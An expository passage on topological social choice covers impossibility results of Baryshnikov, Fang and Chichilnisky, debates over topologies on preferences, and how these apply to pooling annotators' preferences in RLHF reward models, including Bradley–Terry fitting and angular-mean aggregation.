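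Now let all the agents move from one site to the next, one at a time. By unanimity, the group's choice must also end up one site further on. Going round the lake the other way would take k − 1 steps, and there are only n moves, so if n is less than k − 1, the choice must go forward with the agents. After the agents complete a full circuit, the choice has gone round once, so 1 = nd, which is impossible.

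This derivation excludes a rule whenever there are at least five sites and k is greater than n + 1. That includes all the cases where k > 2n and some others, such as six sites and three people.

A rule exists for two people and four sites. Number the sites 0 to 3. If the two people name neighbouring sites, the group chooses the odd-numbered one, and if they name opposite sites, it chooses site 0. When one person switches to a neighbouring site, the group's choice moves by at most one site.

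A rule also exists whenever there are at least k − 1 people. One such rule is to number the sites from 0 to k − 1, average the numbers people name, and round down. The only difficult move is between sites k − 1 and 0, which are neighbours on the lake but have very different numbers. Such a move changes the total by k − 1, so with n ≥ k − 1 people it changes the average by at most 1.

The six rankings in Baryshnikov's band are like six sites round a lake. So for groups of two, three or four agents, no anonymous and unanimous rule ensures that when one agent swaps two adjacent options, society's ranking changes by at most one such swap. For five agents, the rounded average does. Number the rankings as follows:

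| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | acb | cab | cba | bca | bac |

Suppose two agents have abc and three have bac. The average is 15/5 = 3, so society's ranking is cba, which puts c first even though every agent puts it last. The rule is stable because society's ranking moves one step each time an agent switches from bac to abc, going the long way round.

Stability therefore becomes easier to satisfy as the group grows. It limits the effect of one agent's move, but in a large group many small effects can add up to an absurd result. Stability allows this rule, although the Pareto condition excludes it.

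### Weakening strict preferences to ties

Fang's condition, face-monotonicity, limits how society's ranking can change when agents stop distinguishing between some options, so it doesn't require measuring distance. One ranking is coarser than another if we can get it from the other by merging neighbouring groups of tied options. For example, merging a and b in a > b > c gives a ~ b > c, where ~ means a tie. Face-monotonicity requires that if some agents replace their rankings with coarser ones, society's ranking either stays the same or becomes coarser, so it can't gain a new strict comparison or reverse an old one.

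The name comes from dividing the sphere of scores that gave Baryshnikov's complex its shape. Each point on the sphere determines a ranking, with ties wherever scores are equal, and all the points with the same ranking form one tile.

With three options, the sphere is a circle. The six rankings without ties are arcs, and the six with one tie are the points where neighbouring arcs meet. For example, a ~ b > c is the point between abc and bac. With four options, the 24 rankings without ties are triangles on an ordinary sphere. The 36 rankings with exactly one tied pair are the edges, and the 14 rankings with only two groups are the corners. Making a ranking coarser moves us from a tile to a part of its boundary, called a face.

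Fang excludes total indifference, which does not correspond to any point on the sphere. Total indifference is coarser than every other ranking, so including it would fill the sphere's hole.

Fang then builds a complex from any set of admissible rankings, with a vertex for each ranking. An edge joins two rankings if one is coarser than the other, a triangle joins three if they form a chain from fine to coarse, and longer chains give higher-dimensional pieces. If all rankings except total indifference are admissible, this complex has the shape of the sphere.

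Fang's theorem states that if a set of rankings has an anonymous, unanimous and face-monotonic rule for some number of agents n ≥ 2, then every component of its complex is contractible. Face-monotonicity ensures that the rule sends chains of profiles to chains of rankings, or to single rankings, so the rule extends to a continuous map on the whole complex, as in Baryshnikov's proof. The extended map is still anonymous and unanimous, so Weinberger's theorem applies. With three or more options, the full set of rankings has no such rule because a sphere isn't contractible.

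### How a truthful tie can hurt a voter

The Borda count with a fixed tie-break violates face-monotonicity. In Fang's example, three committee members rank three proposals, and the top two go to a final vote. Each member's ranking gives the proposals 2, 1 and 0 points, and proposals tied in that ranking share their points equally. If totals are equal, the tie-break puts a before b and b before c.

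Suppose member 1 considers a and b equally good and c worse, while members 2 and 3 have bca and cab. Member 1 can report the tie or pretend to prefer a to b:

| Member 1 reports | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Social ranking | Finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 3 | 3 | 3 | abc | a and b |
| a ~ b > c | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | bca | b and c |

Member 1 loses a good finalist by reporting the tie truthfully, and so does better by inventing a strict preference. Face-monotonicity prevents this reversal. If the invented preference leads to abc, the truthful report can only lead to abc or a coarser ranking, so c can't overtake a.

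The condition still leaves some reasons to exaggerate. It allows the truthful report to change society's ranking from abc to a > b ~ c, which ties b and c even though member 1 cares how they are ranked.

### Where a face-monotonic rule exists

Suppose all agents rank one option, d, strictly last but may rank the others in any way. The ranking in which all the other options are tied above d is coarser than every other admissible ranking. The complex can therefore shrink to that vertex, so it is contractible.

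Fang's rule for this case is the meet, which is the finest ranking that is coarser than or equal to every agent's ranking. Society ranks a set of options strictly above all the others only if every agent does. If the agents' rankings are abcd and acbd, both put a alone at the top and d alone at the bottom, so society's ranking is a > b ~ c > d. A similar rule works if all agents have the same best option.

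The meet is often indecisive, and it can violate the Pareto condition. If the agents rank the options abcd and bcad, the only line they share is the one above d, so society has a ~ b ~ c > d even though both agents prefer b to c.

With three options, single-peaked preferences give a better rule. Order the options a, b, c along a line. Leaving out the rankings acb, cab and a ~ c > b, in which b is last, opens the circle and leaves nine rankings in a row:

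| Position | Ranking | Position | Ranking | Position | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a > b ~ c | 4 | b > a > c | 7 | b ~ c > a |
| 2 | a > b > c | 5 | b > a ~ c | 8 | c > b > a |
| 3 | a ~ b > c | 6 | b > c > a | 9 | c > a ~ b |

If the number of agents is odd, society takes the median position. If it is even, the rule adds an extra vote at position 5 and then takes the median. For example, if one agent has abc and another has cba, their positions are 2 and 8. The extra vote at 5 is the median, so society has b > a ~ c.

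Rankings without ties are at even positions, and the coarser ones are at odd positions on either side. An agent who introduces a tie therefore moves one place. The median either stays in place or moves with that agent to the same coarser ranking, so the rule is face-monotonic. It also meets the Pareto condition, because the rankings that put one option above another form an unbroken stretch of the row. If the number of agents is even, the extra vote favours b, but only when the agents disagree.

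Fang proves that the complex of single-peaked rankings is also contractible for any larger number of options, but leaves open whether a rule always exists. More generally, the theorem gives a necessary condition for a rule, and Fang doesn't prove that it is sufficient. Chichilnisky and Heal's theorem gives a continuous rule on a contractible complex, but that rule may send a profile of rankings to a point partway along an edge, which isn't a ranking.

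Fang also applies the theorem to allocating n houses to n people who each care only about their own house. One person's possible preferences over allocations form a sphere, and Fang concludes that no rule exists for n ≥ 3. But the theorem requires all agents to have the same admissible preferences. Here they differ, because each person is indifferent between allocations that give them the same house, and which allocations those are depends on the person. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the housing problem as described.

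### Comparing the conditions

A useful replacement for continuity should exclude rules when the set of rankings has a hole and allow them when restricting preferences removes it. We can test this with three options:

| Condition, with anonymity and unanimity | All rankings | Single-peaked rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Baigent's proximity preservation | no rule | no rule |
| At most one swap in society's ranking for one swap by an agent | no rule for two to four agents, but some rules for five or more | the median |
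| Face-monotonicity, with ties but not total indifference | no rule | the median |

Baigent's condition fails the test because Eckert and Lane's argument doesn't use the shape of the set of rankings. The condition excludes the median on single-peaked rankings for the same reason it excludes averaging on the quarter circle. Limiting the effect of a swap matches continuity more closely for small groups, and it needs only a list of which rankings are neighbours.

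Face-monotonicity is the closest match here and doesn't depend on the number of agents, but it applies only to changes that introduce or remove ties. If the agents' rankings and society's ranking must all be strict, no admissible ranking is coarser than another, so every rule is face-monotonic, including all 470 billion rules for two agents.

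## Indifference, intensity, lotteries and the dispute over continuity

Fang's theorem leaves out total indifference because including it would fill the hole in the set of rankings. Including it might also repair Chichilnisky's continuous model. Adding the agents' arrows and scaling the sum to length one fails only when the arrows cancel, and we could let society be totally indifferent in that case.

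### Indifference when the arrows cancel

Suppose the agents have linear preferences over parks and roads. Society's preference can be any point on the circle or the origin, which represents total indifference. It is the direction of the sum of the agents' arrows, or the origin if the arrows sum to zero.

This rule is anonymous and unanimous, and it meets the Pareto condition even when the arrows cancel and society is indifferent. In that case, the agents' gains from any change to the budget, measured along their arrows, add up to zero, so no change benefits every agent.

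The rule is not continuous in the ordinary sense. If agent 1's preference is at 0 degrees and agent 2's moves from 179 to 181, the social preference jumps from about 90 degrees to total indifference and then to about 270. Both moves are jumps because total indifference is the origin, which is one unit away from every point of the circle.

Lauwers reports that Le Breton and Uriarte found a topology in which the rule is continuous. Points on the circle keep their usual neighbourhoods, but the only neighbourhood of total indifference is the whole space. A rule is continuous at a profile if, for every neighbourhood of the result, all close enough profiles give results in that neighbourhood. This always holds where the result is total indifference, because the whole space contains every result.

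In this topology, every neighbourhood of total indifference overlaps every neighbourhood of any other preference, so the space is not Hausdorff. A sequence in which society's preference is always p converges to total indifference as well as to p. Schenone's *Final topology for preference spaces* (2020) gives an economic reason to avoid this. If every consumer in a sequence has the same preference and the same demand, their demands shouldn't converge to a different demand.

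Le Breton and Uriarte rejected the topology, but others have since adopted it. Greenfield and Zhang (2018), in *Null preference and the resolution of the topological social choice paradox*, add total indifference to the possible social preferences, which makes the space of social preferences contractible. Every preference can stay where it is until the last instant and then move to total indifference, because this counts as a continuous deformation in this topology. Greenfield and Zhang show that society is indifferent exactly at tied profiles, and that on a sphere these have measure zero, so a randomly drawn profile almost never ties.

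The axioms alone don't guarantee that ties are rare. Suppose society adopts the midpoint of two agents' preferences when they are less than one degree apart, and is totally indifferent otherwise. This rule is also anonymous, unanimous and continuous in Le Breton and Uriarte's topology, yet society moves from a preference at 0.45 degrees to total indifference when the agents go from 0 and 0.9 degrees to 0 and 1.

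Decisions based on the social preference can still jump under this kind of continuity. Suppose the town moves its budget one unit in society's preferred direction, and leaves it unchanged if society is indifferent. Under the original rule, the budget still swings from almost one more unit of roads to almost one fewer as agent 2's preference passes 180 degrees. In fact, if budgets have their ordinary topology, a budget that depends continuously on the social preference must be constant. In the topology on preferences, a sequence that stays at any preference p converges to total indifference, so the budget at p must equal the budget at total indifference.

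Another problem arises if agents can be totally indifferent too, under the same topology. Suppose agent 1 is indifferent, agent 2 has preference p, and society has some direction q. Every preference is close to agent 1's, so by continuity society stays at q whatever agent 1 reports. If agent 1 reports p, unanimity requires society to have p, so q is p and agent 2 decides alone. By continuity, agent 2 also decides alone at any p′ close enough to p. But then society has p′ when agent 1 has p and agent 2 has p′, and p when they swap preferences, which violates anonymity. With two agents, society must therefore be indifferent whenever either agent is, even if the other has a preference.

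In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, Chichilnisky (1983) objects that a rule of this kind produces total indifference for some version of Condorcet's profile. For example, suppose three agents are at 0, 240 and 120 degrees, and the options are a = (3.37, 3), b = (2.5, 1.5) and c = (1.63, 3). The agents rank them abc, bca and cab, and their arrows cancel. Chichilnisky finds indifference unacceptable here, whereas Huang regards it as the natural result when preferences cancel. A tie between a, b and c does seem fair because the profile is symmetric, but society is then indifferent among all budgets, and the town still has to choose one.

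### Where the discontinuity comes from

Huang traces the source of the discontinuity by splitting an aggregation rule into two steps. The first derives a social utility function from the agents' preferences, and the second discards the function's scale and keeps only the ranking. Huang proves that the first step can be continuous, anonymous and consistent with the Pareto condition, even if preferences have whole regions of indifference.

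To construct such a function, Huang essentially scores each option by the share of all options that an agent likes less, with a correction for regions of indifference, and averages the scores. This resembles the Borda count.

Suppose parks and roads each range from 1 to 4. An agent at 0 degrees gives an option with x units of parks the score (x − 1)/3, and an agent at 180 degrees gives it (4 − x)/3. The two scores average 1/2 for every option, so society is indifferent. If the second agent is at 179 degrees instead, the average rises slightly with roads, from about 0.496 to 0.504. At 181 degrees, it falls by the same amount as roads increase. Moving the second agent from 179 to 181 degrees therefore hardly changes the social utility function but almost reverses the ranking.

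The same approach is continuous when the average can't become flat. Lauwers describes a general construction that assigns one utility function to each preference in a continuous way, combines the functions, and ranks the options by the result. For preferences over income distributions, Le Breton and colleagues assume that everyone regards a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as reducing inequality. Everyone's inequality measure then falls after such a transfer, so the average also falls and the preferences never cancel completely.

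Discarding the scale also explains Le Breton and Uriarte's topology, which is exactly what results for linear preferences. The functions u, u/10, u/100, ... represent the same preference, but they approach the constant function 0, which represents total indifference. If close utility functions must represent close preferences, every neighbourhood of total indifference must contain every preference. Schenone concludes from this that the topology is trivial, meaning that its only open sets are the empty set and the whole space. That seems too strong, because the utility functions that put a strictly above b form an open set, so the preferences that do so should too.

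Huang suggests using different topologies for agents and society. People who are indifferent wouldn't notice or report an extremely slight preference, so the topology for agents should treat indifference and slight preference as separate. A social procedure can be more precise, so the topology for society could let a vanishing preference approach indifference. With this weaker topology for society, Huang obtains continuous rules for general preferences, but leaves open whether it is the right one.

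Chen and Huang (2017), in *Existence Theorems of Continuous Social Aggregation for Infinite Discrete Alternatives*, give a simpler version for an infinite list of separate options. Suppose the social ranking keeps switching between a just above b and b just above a, while the rest stays the same. In their topology for society, this sequence converges to a tie between a and b, although society always strictly prefers one to the other. In their topology for agents, it doesn't converge. The weaker topology for society therefore makes a continuous rule possible partly because it lets repeated reversals converge to a tie.

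Chichilnisky's own treatment of vanishing gradients has problems too. Lauwers reports that Le Breton and Uriarte found her topology for this case to be non-Hausdorff. Huang adds that Chichilnisky's definition of convergence is inconsistent, because it ignores every option at which any preference in the sequence has a zero gradient. Deleting the first preference can bring some of those options back into the comparison, so a convergent sequence can stop converging. Comparing the arrows at every option, including arrows of length zero, makes the definition sound and the impossibility proof work.

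### The closed convergence topology

The closed convergence topology represents a preference by the set of all pairs (a, b) for which a is at least as good as b. Two preferences are close if every pair in either set is near some pair in the other. Schenone traces this approach to Debreu and the name to Werner Hildenbrand.

This topology handles ideal points better than the distance between unit arrows. Suppose two agents have ideals at (2, 3) and (2.01, 3), and each ranks options by how close they are to their ideal. Halfway between the two ideals, the arrows point in opposite directions, so their distance is 2, the greatest possible. But away from the edge of the square, shifting both options by a hundredth of a unit turns each comparison one agent makes into one the other makes, so the preferences are close under closed convergence, as they should be.

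In this topology, total indifference isn't close to the linear preferences. Under total indifference, an option with 1 unit of parks is at least as good as one with 4. To make this true for an agent at 0 degrees, we would have to move each option by 1.5 units. So the rule that adds the arrows and returns indifference when they cancel is still discontinuous.

The topology does change which larger spaces have a rule. Since very distant ideal points give almost linear preferences, we can combine the linear preferences with all the ideal-point preferences into a closed disc. The linear preferences form its edge, and an ideal at distance R from the centre of the square corresponds to a point at distance R/(1 + R) from the centre of the disc. Under closed convergence, nearby points of the disc represent nearby preferences, so averaging points of the disc is a Chichilnisky rule on a space that contains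 every linear preference. For example, if two agents have linear preferences at 0 and 180 degrees, society's ideal is the centre of the square.

This does not contradict the earlier argument that no space containing all the linear preferences has a rule, because that argument relied on the arrow of the social preference at one fixed option changing continuously. Under closed convergence, that arrow can reverse abruptly when an ideal point passes the option, even though the preference as a whole hardly changes.

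The rule violates the Pareto condition. If two agents are at 0 and 120 degrees, society's ideal is about (3, 3.37). Both agents prefer (3.05, 3.87) to this point, but society does not.

Le Breton and Uriarte used the topology of closed convergence to get a rule for strictly quasi-concave preferences. In 1991 Chichilnisky replied that her rules for preferences with a unique peak work in both this topology and the smooth one. She maintained that these rules don't extend to the whole space of preferences, which she says is not contractible. She also said that Le Breton and Uriarte's example contained an error. If the whole space has no rule under closed convergence, linear preferences can't be the only reason, because the circle they form can be shrunk to a point through the ideal-point preferences in the disc.

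### Keeping intensities

Chichilnisky scales every arrow to length one. If we skip this step for linear preferences, each agent has an arrow of any length, including zero. Longer arrows represent stronger preferences, and the space is the whole plane. The plane is convex, so the average

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n

is continuous, anonymous and unanimous. Total indifference is now an ordinary point, and society can approach it gradually as the agents' arrows come closer to cancelling.

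Suppose agent 1 has the arrow (1, 0) and agent 2 has (−1, 0). The average is (0, 0), so society is indifferent. If agent 1 has (10, 0) instead, the average is (4.5, 0), and society wants more parks, even though neither agent's ranking has changed. This result assumes that agent 1's preference is now ten times as strong as agent 2's, which their rankings can neither support nor refute. Anyone who averages scores from several sources, such as learned reward functions, needs a similar assumption about scale.

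The rule also rewards exaggeration. If agent 1's true arrow is (1, 0), reporting (10, 0) moves society from indifference to what agent 1 wants. Agent 2 can reply with (−20, 0), and the exaggeration can continue without limit. In general, an agent can obtain any social arrow w by reporting nw minus the sum of the others' arrows, so every agent is a manipulator.

Capping the arrows at length one stops the escalation. The space of arrows is then a disc, and averaging is still a Chichilnisky rule. But agents who want to push society as far as possible in their own direction will all report arrows of full length, however mild their preferences are. We are then back to adding unit arrows, except that the social arrow keeps its length. When the agents are at 0 and 179 degrees, that length is only about 0.009. As agent 2 passes 180 degrees, the budget changes smoothly if the town adjusts it in proportion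 to the social arrow, but still jumps if the town uses only the arrow's direction.

### Utilities with a common scale

We might try to keep some information about intensity without comparing people's units by using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, which represent preferences over lotteries. An agent with utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 for three options is indifferent between having the middle one for certain and tossing a fair coin between the other two. Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves every such comparison unchanged.

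Chichilnisky therefore normalises each agent's utilities so that the worst option has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. For example, the utilities (3, 7, 5) become (0, 1, 0.5). An agent who is indifferent among all three options has utilities (0, 0, 0). In a 1985 journal article, she proved that no Chichilnisky rule exists for these utilities if the number of options is finite and at least three.

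With three options a, b and c, an agent with the ranking abc has utilities (1, t, 0), where t is strictly between 0 and 1. As t varies, these points form a line segment. The other five strict rankings give five more segments, and the six segments form a loop, meeting where two options tie. With k options, we get a sphere of dimension k − 2. Total indifference is a separate point at a distance of at least 1 from this sphere.

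If no agent is totally indifferent, continuity and unanimity keep the social preference on the sphere. Likewise, in any disconnected space, they keep it in a given component when all agents' preferences lie there. Restricting a Chichilnisky rule to the sphere would therefore give a Chichilnisky rule on the sphere, which is impossible.

If we average utilities and then normalise the result, a small change in one agent's utilities can reverse society's preference. If agent 1 has utilities (1, 0.5, 0) and agent 2 has (0, 0.52, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.51, 0.5), which normalises to (0, 1, 0). If agent 2's utility for b falls to 0.48, the average is (0.5, 0.49, 0.5), which normalises to (1, 0, 1). The option b goes from best to worst in society's ranking because normalising magnifies a difference of 0.01 to the full scale.

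The average is continuous if we normalise the agents' utilities but not society's, but the social utilities may then lie outside the original space, as (0.5, 0.51, 0.5) does. Giving everyone the same minimum and maximum utility also involves what Chichilnisky calls a weak form of interpersonal comparison.

Agents can still gain by misreporting. Suppose agent 1's true utilities are (1, 0.6, 0) and agent 2's are (0.5, 1, 0). The average is (0.75, 0.8, 0), so b comes first. If agent 1 reports (1, 0, 0), the average is (0.75, 0.5, 0), so a, agent 1's favourite, comes first.

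With infinitely many options, Chichilnisky finds that a rule does exist, because a sphere of infinite dimension is contractible. To show this for infinite sequences of length one, we first gradually turn (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …). The two sequences are never opposite, so no sequence along the way is zero and each can be rescaled to length one. Every sequence now starts with zero, so we can turn them all into (1, 0, 0, …) in the same way. This argument doesn't work for finite lists because they have no extra place to shift into.

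She doesn't find this solution satisfactory, because the rule is a limit of rules that violate unanimity on finite sets of options. The rule also depends on leaving out Arrow's independence condition. She notes that Kalai and Schmeidler's Arrow-like impossibility result for cardinal preferences holds even with infinitely many options, because independence reduces the problem to finite sets.

### Drawing one agent by lot

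A group can draw one agent at random, with equal chances, and adopt that agent's preference instead of combining everyone's. Economists call this random dictatorship. If we treat the outcome as a lottery over preferences, the procedure is anonymous, and when all agents have the same preference, the lottery gives it for certain. The procedure is also continuous if two lotteries count as close when we can match the probability in one with equal probability on nearby preferences in the other. For example, if there are two agents, with agent 1 at 0 degrees and agent 2 moving from 179 to 181, each agent's preference keeps a probability of one half, so the lottery changes only slightly.

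The theorem doesn't exclude drawing lots, because the result is a lottery over P rather than a point of P. We can't convert each lottery into a single preference without violating one of the axioms. If a continuous map from lotteries to preferences sent every lottery that gives one preference with certainty to that preference, then drawing lots and applying the map would be a Chichilnisky rule. No such rule exists on the circle, so the map can't exist there either.

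Random dictatorship has some advantages over averaging intensities. It needs no comparison between people, and agents can't gain by misreporting, because a report matters only if the agent who made it is drawn. Whenever all agents agree, the social preference also agrees with them. But the draw makes one agent a dictator, so with 99 agents at 0 degrees and one at 180, there is a 1 per cent chance that one person overrules everyone else. If two agents have ideal points on opposite sides of the square, the draw never gives the compromise in the middle, even if both would prefer it to the gamble.

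### Is continuity a reasonable requirement?

Continuity is attractive mainly because people make errors when they report or measure preferences. How well it protects against these errors depends on how steep the rule is, as Baigent's nearly discontinuous rule showed. This protection also depends on the topology, since the same rule for adding arrows can be continuous or discontinuous depending on how we treat total indifference.

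Baigent and Peter Huang (1990), in *Topological Social Choice*, argue that neither side in the dispute had justified its topology. (Peter Huang is not the Huang who studied singular preferences.) Every function is continuous in some topology, such as the discrete one, so anyone who requires continuity must also explain why certain preferences count as close. Le Breton and Uriarte had pointed to the popularity of the closed convergence topology in the theory of market equilibrium. Baigent and Peter Huang reply that "vices are popular, as well as virtues", so popularity does not justify the choice.

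Closed convergence is popular there because, roughly, it is the weakest topology that separates different preferences and makes consumers' choices from their budgets vary continuously with their preferences. Consumers therefore count as similar if they choose similarly. In social choice, individuals don't choose the social state, and their preferences may be judgments about how well off society would be, so there may be no individual choices to compare. Baigent and Peter Huang find even less reason to use Chichilnisky's smooth topologies, because they can think of no question in social choice that requires smoothness.

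Lauwers describes Chichilnisky's attitude as more pragmatic. She thinks social choice benefits from closer ties to the rest of economics, and sees no reason to avoid topological methods if they help. That supports studying continuous models, but it doesn't determine which topology to use.

Schenone shows that if we assume nothing about which options are close, and require only that continuity in preferences match continuity in utilities, then allowing ties makes the space of preferences non-Hausdorff, even if total indifference is excluded. Allowing only strict preferences makes the space Hausdorff, but then no preference can change gradually into another. Assuming a topology on the options can avoid this trade-off, but it excludes preferences that aren't continuous in that topology.

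Baigent and Peter Huang also note that Chichilnisky's definition of closeness between profiles depends on who holds which preference. The profiles (p, q) and (q, p) can be far apart, although an anonymous rule treats them alike. Baigent had already shown that the impossibility remains if we compare profiles without regard to names. This is because an anonymous rule gives the same result for every order of the agents, so it is continuous under one definition exactly when it is continuous under the other.

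They propose returning to finite rankings and the distance that counts disagreements between them. Kemeny and Snell derived this distance from axioms, and Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, used it in some of the earliest work on voting. Baigent and Peter Huang see the lack of comparable axioms for a topology on preferences as a sign that topology is the wrong tool.

But measuring disagreement also works for linear preferences, where it supports Chichilnisky. Each agent favours half of all directions in which the budget could change. If two agents' preferred directions are g degrees apart, they disagree on a share g/180 of all directions. Agents one degree apart disagree on less than 1 per cent of them, and agents with opposite preferences disagree on all of them. Using this share as the distance between preferences gives the ordinary topology on the circle, so the impossibility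 holds.

Kemeny and Snell's distance counts a tie against a strict preference as half a disagreement. By this measure, total indifference is as far from every linear preference as two linear preferences at right angles are from each other. Measuring disagreement this way therefore does not justify the topology that makes society's indifference continuous.

For preferences with ideal points, however, it agrees with closed convergence. Agents with ideals at (2, 3) and (2.01, 3) disagree on very few pairs of options, however much their arrows differ between those points. Under closed convergence, the disc of linear and ideal-point preferences has a Chichilnisky rule, as we saw. So the topology behind the impossibility is easier to defend as natural for linear preferences alone than for spaces that also include preferences with ideal points.

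## AI systems trained on pooled human preferences

Researchers who study how AI systems learn from people often assume linear preferences, the case in which Chichilnisky's impossibility is easiest to defend. Developers use people's judgments to teach large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which answers are better. People disagree, so the training has to combine their preferences in some way, even if nobody has deliberately chosen a rule.

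### From comparisons to a reward function

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer pools these choices and fits a reward function r, which gives each response a score. The developer then trains the language model further to make it more likely to produce responses with high scores.

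The fit usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share of annotators who prefer response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Annotators are predicted to split evenly between two options with equal rewards, and to favor the higher-reward option by a larger majority as the gap grows. The developer looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. This procedure treats annotators as interchangeable, so it is anonymous. Halpern and colleagues say it also treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion.

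If the developer knows the vote on every pair and each response can have any reward, the fitted rewards rank the responses exactly as the Borda count does. RLHF therefore violates independence, as the Borda count does. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest reward. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

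This is not necessarily a reason to abandon the Borda count. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues conclude that any method based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

### What happens near an even split

Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and they differ in a single feature, such as whether the answer includes an example. If a share p of annotators prefers A, the fitted gap in reward is

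r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The gap is about 0.004 if 50.1 per cent prefer A and about −0.004 if 49.9 per cent do, so a very small change in the reward reverses the ranking.

How much this matters depends on how the language model uses the reward. In the usual formulation, training multiplies the original probability of each response y by e^(βr(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If the model was originally equally likely to give either answer, it gives A with these probabilities:

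| Annotators who prefer A | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 1,000 | Always pick the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 0.004 | 50.1% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 49.9% | −0.004 | 49.9% | 1.8% | 0% |

If a model samples its answers, their probabilities change continuously with the reward for any fixed β. But when β is large, a small change in the reward can shift those probabilities sharply, so continuity offers little protection. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can magnify seemingly minor errors in the reward.

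This jump occurs because the winner changes all at once, even when the share of votes in a large population changes almost gradually. Chichilnisky's theorem doesn't explain it, since majority voting satisfies her axioms when there is only one feature, as it does with a single good.

A gap near zero could also mean either that everyone is nearly indifferent or that two equal camps have strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish these cases, but two can, under mild conditions, in models with linear rewards.

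### Rewards as directions

The linear social choice model, which Luise Ge and colleagues introduced in 2024, describes each response y by a list of d features, φ(y). These might be the numbers that a trained language model uses internally to represent the text. The reward is the inner product of the features with a parameter vector θ:

r(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + θ₂φ₂(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y).

Each annotator also has a vector of this kind. The model has the same form as linear preferences over parks and roads, with features instead of goods. The ranking of responses therefore depends only on the direction of θ, which is a point on a circle or sphere.

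Chichilnisky's theorem covers any rule that takes the annotators' directions and returns one direction. If there are two or more features and every direction is allowed, no such rule can be continuous, anonymous and unanimous at once.

RLHF doesn't quite fit Chichilnisky's theorem because its output is a vector with a length. The vector can shrink to zero and grow again in the opposite direction, as when we average preferences with intensities. The impossibility applies again only if we discard the length, for example by always choosing the response with the highest reward.

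Annotators also report choices, not the preference directions used in Chichilnisky's model. If an annotator always picks the response they prefer, the label stays the same as their direction turns, then flips when it passes the point where the two responses tie. A rule that depends only on labels from a fixed set of comparisons therefore can't be continuous in the annotators' directions unless such flips don't affect its output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choices are partly random and their probabilities change gradually as directions turn, but those probabilities also depend on how strongly each annotator feels.

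### Averaging the angles

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study rules that combine several directions into one. They assume each group's direction is known and seek a form of proportionality. If a group makes up 40 per cent of the population, the system's ranking should agree with the group's on at least 40 per cent of pairs of options, on average over time.

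They also assume that the items the system ranks are spread evenly in all directions, so two directions g degrees apart again rank a share g/180 of pairs in opposite order. The system agrees with a group of population share α on at least a share α of pairs, which is the group's due, if the system's direction is within 180(1 − α) degrees of the group's.

Suppose the preferences of 60 per cent of people point to 0 degrees and those of the other 40 per cent point to 180. Adding the arrows, weighted by group size, puts the system at 0 degrees, where it agrees with the larger group on every pair and with the smaller group on none. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to the groups' directions. In this example, 72 and 288 degrees both minimise the sum, and either direction agrees with the larger group on 60 per cent of pairs and with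 the smaller on 40 per cent. Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is always proportional in this sense when there are two or more features.

Both 72 and 288 degrees minimise the sum, so the angular mean needs a tie-break, and it is discontinuous at this point. If the smaller group moves from 179 to 181 degrees, the angular mean jumps from about 72 to about 288. Adding the arrows moves the result only from about 2 degrees through 0 to about 358, but it avoids the jump by making the larger group a topological dictator.

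No continuous rule can be proportional here. Proportionality means that the system's direction is never exactly opposite to any group's. If one group's direction goes once round the circle while another's stays fixed, the system's direction never reaches the point opposite the fixed group's, so it makes no net turn. Every group's degree is therefore 0. But if all the groups share a direction and go round together, the system's direction is never opposite to theirs, so it makes one turn. By the sum formula, the degrees must then add up to 1, which is impossible if they are all 0. The argument doesn't depend on anonymity or the exact form of unanimity, and it also works on spheres.

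How often the conflict arises depends on how much people differ. In data from the Moral Machine project, which asked people about dilemmas for self-driving cars, the directions of 137 participants were at most 53.5 degrees apart. Directions this close all lie in one half of the sphere, so their arrows can't cancel. In this data set and two others on kidney allocation and food donation, the angular mean was within about 1.2 degrees of the normalised sum of the arrows.

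When Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that separated people most, the rules differed more. On the kidney data, the sum of the arrows gave the worst-off participant 0.3 times their proportional share of agreement, while the angular mean gave 3.3 times. With 404 participants, though, one person's proportional share is agreement on only a quarter of 1 per cent of pairs, so proportionality protects individuals much less than large minorities. Even the angular mean disagreed with the worst-off participant on more than 99 per cent of pairs.

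### When the fit rejects a unanimous preference

Standard reward learning can fail even where topology presents no obstacle. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives examples with three voters on the quarter circle, where we have already seen seven Chichilnisky rules. Two voters are at 0 degrees and care only about the first feature, while the third is at 90 degrees and cares only about the second.

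We can adapt their construction to four responses and a linear reward:

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Fitted reward (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| Y | 0.5 | −1.02 | 0.52 |
| Z | 2 | −2.88 | 0.88 |

All three voters prefer X to W because X is slightly better on both features, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives X the lower reward. The fitted vector is close to (−1, −1), which points at 225 degrees, so the learned reward falls whenever both features improve.

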